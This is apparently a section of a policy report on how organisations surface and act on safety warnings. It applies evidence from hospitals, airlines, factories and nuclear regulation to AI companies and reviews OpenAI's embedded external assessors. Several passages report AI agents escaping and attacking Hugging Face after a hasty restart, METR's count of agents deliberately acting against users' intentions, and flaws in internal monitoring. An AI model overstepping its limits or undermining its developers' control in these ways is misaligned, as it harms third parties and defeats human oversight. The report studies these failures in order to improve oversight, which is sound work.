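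## What is known about the remedies

Hospitals, airlines, factories and nuclear regulators had already tried most of the remedies that OpenAI adopted after its July incident, some of them for decades. An organisation can bring information up to the person who decides, give the decision to someone who already has the information, send the decision-maker's own people closer to the work, or settle the question before anyone is under pressure.

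### Rules that force a warning upwards

An escalation rule, like the one OpenAI plans, lists the signs that staff must report, whom they must tell and how quickly. Many hospitals have a similar rule that lets any nurse or doctor call an emergency team, without asking the doctor in charge, as soon as a patient's pulse, breathing or blood pressure crosses a set limit. The MERIT study (2005), a large randomised trial, tested this idea by introducing such teams in about half of 23 Australian hospitals. Staff there made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, compared with 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without them, and chance could easily explain that difference.

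Staff often did not follow the rule. They called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went into intensive care. Later studies have tended to find fewer cardiac arrests, but most compare the same hospitals before and after the change, and other care may have improved over the same period.

An AI company could check compliance more easily than a hospital can, because agents leave logs. It could search a month of logs for the behaviour on its list and count how often staff escalated it. A deadline should also come with a default, so that if an executive has not answered within 30 minutes, someone else gets the right to decide. Otherwise, escalating a warning would only move the delay to someone more senior.

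### Training people to speak up

Airlines began teaching junior pilots to challenge their captains around 1980, after several crashes in which someone in the cockpit had noticed the problem. One version is the two-challenge rule, under which a co-pilot takes control if the captain doesn't properly answer two challenges. Salas and colleagues (2001) reviewed 58 accounts of such training. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better afterwards, but the reviewers could not establish whether flying became safer.

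In a stricter test, Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 71 practising anaesthetists to take a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation. Those who took it first were no more likely to challenge a colleague's questionable decision.

A broader programme in American veterans' hospitals had a better result. Neily and colleagues (2010) found that surgical deaths fell by 18% in a year at 74 hospitals that had trained their operating teams, and by 7% at 34 hospitals that had not yet trained theirs. The study was not randomised, so the first group may have been improving anyway. However, deaths fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme.

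Under the programme, operating theatre teams also began holding briefings before operations and debriefings after them. That may be why it did better than the workshop, which encouraged individuals to be braver but left the meeting itself unchanged. In a release meeting, the equivalent would be for the chair to ask each evaluator for their most serious doubt and only then give an opinion.

### Confidential reports and recorded dissent

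In December 1974 an airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. That airline warned only its own pilots.

NASA began collecting confidential safety reports from pilots and controllers in 1976. It removes the names before sharing anything with the FAA, which generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days. People have sent in more than two million reports. The system has plausibly prevented crashes, but there is no comparable country or period without it to measure it against.

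Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how much is going wrong, so a director who sees few reports cannot infer that there are few problems. Sari and colleagues (2007) reviewed the notes of 1,006 admissions to a British hospital and found 324 safety incidents. The hospital's reporting system had picked up 54 of them. Patients came to harm in 110 of the admissions, and staff had reported only six of those.

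METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for independent researchers to lead or closely review these investigations, run the models involved and interview staff. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four companies in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The right to interview staff would fill the largest gap in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

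Some organisations also let staff send dissent to the top without their managers editing it. Since 1971 the US State Department has had a Dissent Channel, through which diplomats can bypass their own bosses, write to senior officials and expect a reply. In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used it to warn that the Afghan government might collapse soon after American troops left. The secretary of state received the warning, but there was little time left to act, and Kabul fell the following month.

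An AI company could easily attach evaluators' objections, in their own words, to the release file and require the approver to answer them. But executives who receive ten objections to every release may stop reading them. No one has reliably measured whether recorded dissent improves decisions.

### Whistleblower law

Legal protection matters most when a worker's superiors know about a danger and have decided to ignore it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees had exposed 17% of them. Of the employees who were named, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

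The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) considers an employee who foresaw the escape to Hugging Face and warned the government. It is unclear whether the law would have protected that person, because most protections for private-sector workers cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and building a dangerous model may not break any law.

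| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job includes assessing or handling critical safety risks | Dangers that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, and breaches of the act |
| New York, general labour law | Employees, former employees and contractors in any industry | Breaches of law, and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
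| European Union, whistleblower directive | Employees, former employees, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | AI employees; a version attached to the defence bill adds contractors | Substantial and specific dangers to public health, public safety or national security, and breaches of law |

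California's threshold for whistleblower protection is hard to meet for a worker who has seen one odd result and cannot show that it could lead to a catastrophe. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. But the act requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Directors therefore get information that executives do not write. A quarterly report is far too slow for responding to an incident, but it could still influence the next release.

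The European directive covers more people. It lets them report directly to the authorities and requires an employer that punishes them to prove it had a reason other than the report. It is less clear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco.

The federal bill's future is uncertain. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The same month, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, such a law could remove California's protections for AI workers without equally good replacements.

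Even a good law leaves most of the risk with the worker, who may spend years proving the employer's motive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million of equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues note that the law would have been little help to him.

The reasons for a dismissal can also remain in dispute. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that three people whom OpenAI fired that autumn had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that the researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, while the company defended the dismissals as a response to a breach of trust.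 Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but colleagues may become more cautious either way.

### Toyota's cord

Stop authority avoids many of these problems because nobody has to persuade a superior first. When a Toyota assembly worker pulls the cord, a light comes on and a team leader walks over, while the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. The line stops only if they haven't fixed the problem by then.

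Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant (1992) reported that a typical worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times per shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Toyota could allow so many pulls because most barely disrupted production.

The best evidence on the results of giving workers a cord to stop the production line comes from a California factory that General Motors closed and then reopened in 1984 as a joint venture under Toyota's management, with much of the old workforce. In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos reported 45 defects per 100 cars there, compared with 130 at a traditional General Motors plant in Massachusetts. But Toyota's managers had also changed the training, layout, parts supply and union relations, so nobody can say how much the cord contributed. The same problem affects the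 evidence from the Navy's flight decks, where any sailor can halt operations.

A stop cord does little good if workers expect to get in trouble for pulling it. A company can estimate how much its staff trust their authority to stop work by counting how often they use it. If an AI company's on-call engineers have never stopped anything, they may have had no reason to, or they may doubt that their managers would back them.

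### When to stop before asking

As in the Knight Capital example, an on-call engineer should stop a system first when waiting for an executive has the higher expected cost. Let *C* be the cost of a needless stop, *h* the harm that a real fault does per hour and *t* the hours the executive takes to answer, and assume that the executive then always judges correctly. Rearranging the comparison gives a threshold for *p*, the chance of a real fault:

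*p* > *C* / (*ht* + *C*)

If *C* is $0.1 million, *h* is $2 million and approval takes three hours, the threshold is 0.1/6.1, or 1.6%. If the executive answers within five minutes, it rises to 37.5%. A company can therefore reduce its losses either by letting engineers stop the system or by making sure that an executive always answers quickly, though the first is probably easier to arrange at night.

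An engineer who correctly stops the system at the 1.6% threshold will make about 60 needless stops for each real fault. Those needless stops cost $6 million in total, which equals the harm the real fault would have done in three hours. A manager who judges engineers by how often their stops prove necessary will teach them to wait too long.

The formula assigns the same loss, *C*, to every false alarm, but false alarms also slow people's reactions to later alarms. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly the more needless alarms they had heard in the previous two hours. If the sixtieth false alarm delays the response to a real fault, it causes a loss greater than *C*, and the threshold should be higher.

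Cheaper stops help with both problems. Suppose engineers can cut an agent's network access while keeping its work in memory, which reduces the cost of a needless stop to $10,000. Even with a five-minute wait, the threshold then falls from 37.5% to under 6%. Toyota achieved roughly the same thing by letting the production line run for a while after a worker pulled the cord.

A restart deserves more caution than a stop. In the same example, each hour the system is off costs about $33,000. If there is still a 5% chance of a fault, and staff would take an hour to notice its return, restarting now has an expected cost of $100,000, so an hour's check that would reveal the fault is worth the delay. As on a flight deck, whoever approves the restart also needs a wider view than whoever ordered the stop, which is a reason to require someone more senior.

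OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on those failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control. It made the first safeguards deliberately conservative and later adjusted them to reduce needless interruptions. It reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks.

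The company published this account on 20 July. That same day, it discovered that its agents had attacked Hugging Face after a much hastier restart. One part of a company can have a good procedure that another part does not follow. Not For Private Gain lists how quickly to resume after a partial fix among the decisions that OpenAI's non-profit parent must answer for.

### Engineers and inspectors who report elsewhere

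When a senior person has to keep the decision, they can still send someone closer to the work. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, the accident board told NASA to set up a technical authority whose engineers would be responsible for the technical requirements, decide on every exception to them and receive no funding from the shuttle programme. NASA did so, but reorganised the authority within a few years.

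This independence mattered in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer recommended against launching *Discovery* until engineers had redesigned some foam on the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons, overruled them and explained why in public. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* came home safely, though one safe flight is little evidence that Griffin was right. Unlike the officials who launched *Challenger*, Griffin knew about the objections and took responsibility for rejecting them.

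The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants, usually two at each site. Its rules entitle them to the same access as regular plant employees. The commission has limited each posting to seven years so that inspectors don't become too attached to the plant.

Inspectors on site can still miss a serious problem. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had, over years, eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The Government Accountability Office (2004) found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections had produced incomplete and inaccurate information about the plant. Commission officials had considered ordering an earlier shutdown for inspection, but they let the plant run until February. All American nuclear plants have resident inspectors,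 so researchers cannot compare plants with and without them.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would send assessors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes earlier tests of its models by outside groups, but the new assessors will also see parts of how the company trains and monitors those models.

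Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs of models trying to undermine their developers' control. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in the most detail, and they are much narrower than those of a nuclear inspector.

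| | Resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | The regulator | Transluce, but OpenAI must approve them |
| Access | The same as regular employees | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Length of stay | Up to seven years | Six weeks |
| Who pays them | The regulator | Transluce; OpenAI provides computing, equipment and workspace |
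| Who receives the full findings | The regulator | The Safety and Security Committee |

Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can ask for redactions in the public report, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the board committee will receive everything. This may be the most valuable part of the agreement, because it gives the committee's directors an account of the company's alignment tests that executives did not write or shorten.

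Knowledge that isn't written down will be harder to obtain. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen these relationships.

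Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from having gossip published as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over information that is never written down. Apollo can still disclose when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. That conclusion seems fair. No law forced OpenAI to let anyone in, and outsiders with less access have already found faults. METR discovered several new vulnerabilities in a pilot exercise, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). The first embedded assessors had only just begun work in early December, so their results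 are still to come.

The main long-term risk is capture, in which inspectors come to share the interests of the people they inspect. A randomised trial in Gujarat shows how strong capture can be and how to reduce it. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

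OpenAI chose its own assessors, so the programme is closer to the system that failed in Gujarat. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes to return for a larger assessment in 2027 and needs OpenAI's agreement to do so. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought its role looked like contract work. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, assessment by government might be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. A government would still have to recruit evaluators good enough to do the work.

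### Internal auditors and ethics boards

A company can also create an independent internal body. *How to design an AI ethics board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, points out that most directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them, so they need an ally within the company. Internal auditors can fill that role if they report to the directors and check whether the safety process works as the executives describe it. At TSB, an auditor could have asked to see the test results for the second data centre.

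An ethics board could advise directors, review releases or receive complaints from whistleblowers. Two well-known attempts went badly. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board resigned after the company announced plans for armed drones in schools without consulting them. The Axon members had little formal authority, and although their resignations attracted attention, they could resign only once.

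Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams may assess risks less carefully if they expect the board to do it. Constantin describes a similar weakness in central risk teams, where people may file warnings instead of acting on them. Moving risk staff into the engineering teams gives them more direct information but also puts them under more deadline pressure. An auditor who visits the teams but answers to the board might avoid both problems, though no AI company has published evidence that its auditors have changed a release.

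### Thresholds fixed in advance

Executives can set limits before anything is at stake and follow them later. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a version of this at Google. A service with a target of 99.9% uptime can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has been down that long, its team stops releasing new features until it is reliable again. Google's engineers say this ends many arguments between developers and operators, but they are describing their own system. Downtime is also much easier to measure than deception by an AI system.

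Airlines have more data on whether people obey such limits. If an aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up at a set height, often 1,000 or 500 feet, its pilots are supposed to abandon the landing and try again. The Flight Safety Foundation found that pilots abandon the landing in only about 3% of such cases. Nearly all the other landings end safely, so pilots learn that they can ignore the limit, much as the shuttle engineers learned to accept damaged O-rings.

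As part of its response, the foundation advised rewriting criteria that pilots considered unrealistic. A limit that people ignore may be worse than a looser one they follow, so revising a threshold is not always a sign of weakness. AI companies have also set thresholds for abilities that nobody understood well at the time.

The timing of a revision is some evidence of the motive. If a company relaxes a threshold whenever it would block a valuable model, the threshold will stop only models the company could do without. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, partly because competitors were moving ahead, which is the pressure such a pledge was supposed to withstand. But the change was public, so outsiders could criticise it, which they could not have done if executives had made a private exception.

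A company could reduce the temptation to loosen a threshold for a current model by applying the looser threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. The US Constitution similarly delays changes to congressional pay until after the next election. The rule would need an exception so that a threshold that turns out to be too loose could be tightened without delay.

### How strong the evidence is

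This ranking reflects how well the evidence supports each remedy, not how much good the remedy might do in an AI company.

| Rank | Remedy | Best evidence | Main doubt about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside checkers whom the company neither chooses nor pays | Randomised trial with better reporting and less pollution | A model's behaviour is harder to measure than smoke |
| 2 | Team training with regular briefings | Large comparison of hospitals, not randomised | Surgical teams get far more practice than release committees |
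| 3 | Stop authority | Factory and flight-deck practice, supported by arithmetic | No study separates it from other good habits |
| 4 | Escalation triggers | Randomised trial with more calls but no clear benefit to patients | New kinds of misbehaviour may not be on the list |
| 5 | Confidential reporting | Decades of use in aviation | Reports miss most incidents |
| 6 | Thresholds fixed in advance | Economic models, and one company's account | Companies can revise them under pressure |
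| 7 | Whistleblower protection | Records of exposed frauds | Help may come years after the decision |
| 8 | Technical authorities, resident inspectors and recorded dissent | Individual cases | The decision-maker can still overrule or misread the warning |
| 9 | Internal audit and ethics boards | Proposals and a few failures | They may have no power over a release |

OpenAI's embedded assessors are not yet ranked. They would rank near the top if someone other than OpenAI chose them and decided what they could see, and near the resident inspectors if the present terms continue.

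The order of the third and fourth rows is debatable. Escalation triggers have been tested much better than stop authority, but the result was disappointing. The case for stopping first rests on a calculation that holds whenever stopping does little harm and approval is slow. A company can also measure both quantities itself. For example, it could run an unannounced drill at night, record how long an executive takes to answer, and use that time as *t* in the formula.
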